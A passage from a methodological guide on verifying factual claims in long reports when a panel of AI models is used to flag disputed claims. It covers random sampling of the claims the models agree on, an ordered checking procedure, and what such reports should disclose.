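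Checking a random sample of the claims that the panel accepted avoids the problem, since any errors in the sample are real. If a person checks 60 accepted claims against their sources and finds no errors, up to about 6% of accepted claims could still be false. This takes longer than planting errors, but it estimates the share of accepted claims that are false, which is what the report's reader wants to know.

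### A procedure that starts with the sources

The order of the checks matters. If a reviewer runs the panel first and reads only the disputed claims, every shared error passes unread. A better procedure is:

1. Look up every reference automatically, and have a person search for those that the program can't find. Open the source behind every claim that a decision depends on, whether or not the reference exists.
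2. Check statements of law against the current text, including the definitions, exceptions and amendments. Write down which version was used.
3. List the points that the text ought to contain before reading the draft closely, then look for any that are missing.
4. Put the remaining factual claims to models from different developers, in separate sessions and with neutral questions. Ask each model for the passage or source it relies on.
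5. Read the sources for all the claims on which the models conflict, and for a random sample of those on which they agree. Claims that the other outputs don't mention come next, starting with the most important.
6. Leave recommendations out of the count, but check the facts they rest on.

Suppose 200 factual claims remain after the first three steps, and the models conflict on 50 of them. A reviewer with time to check 80 claims should check the 50 disputed ones and 30 chosen at random from the other 150. If 3 of those 30 are false, about 15 of the 150 probably are, and anything from 5 to 38 is plausible. The reviewer then can't rely on the panel's agreement and should ask for time to check the rest. If all 30 are true, the reviewer has some evidence for leaving the others unchecked, though up to 11% of them could still be false.

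This procedure won't save much time on a short policy brief with ten references and a few statements of law, because a person can check everything. It is more useful for long reports or thousands of public comments, where no one can read every source and the panel helps reviewers decide what to check in the time they have.

A report that relies on comparing model outputs should name the models, their versions and the dates of the runs, and publish the prompts. It should state whether the models could search the web and which documents they received. It should also give the rule for accepting a claim, which the reviewer should set before seeing the results. Finally, it should report how many claims the outputs supported, how many they contradicted and how many they didn't mention.

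The most important disclosure is which claims a person checked against a source and how many were wrong, which a statement like "three AI models verified this report" leaves out. The report should give these figures separately for disputed claims and for the random sample of agreed ones, because disputed claims will usually contain more errors. If the reviewer planted errors, the report should describe them and give the interval for the miss rate.
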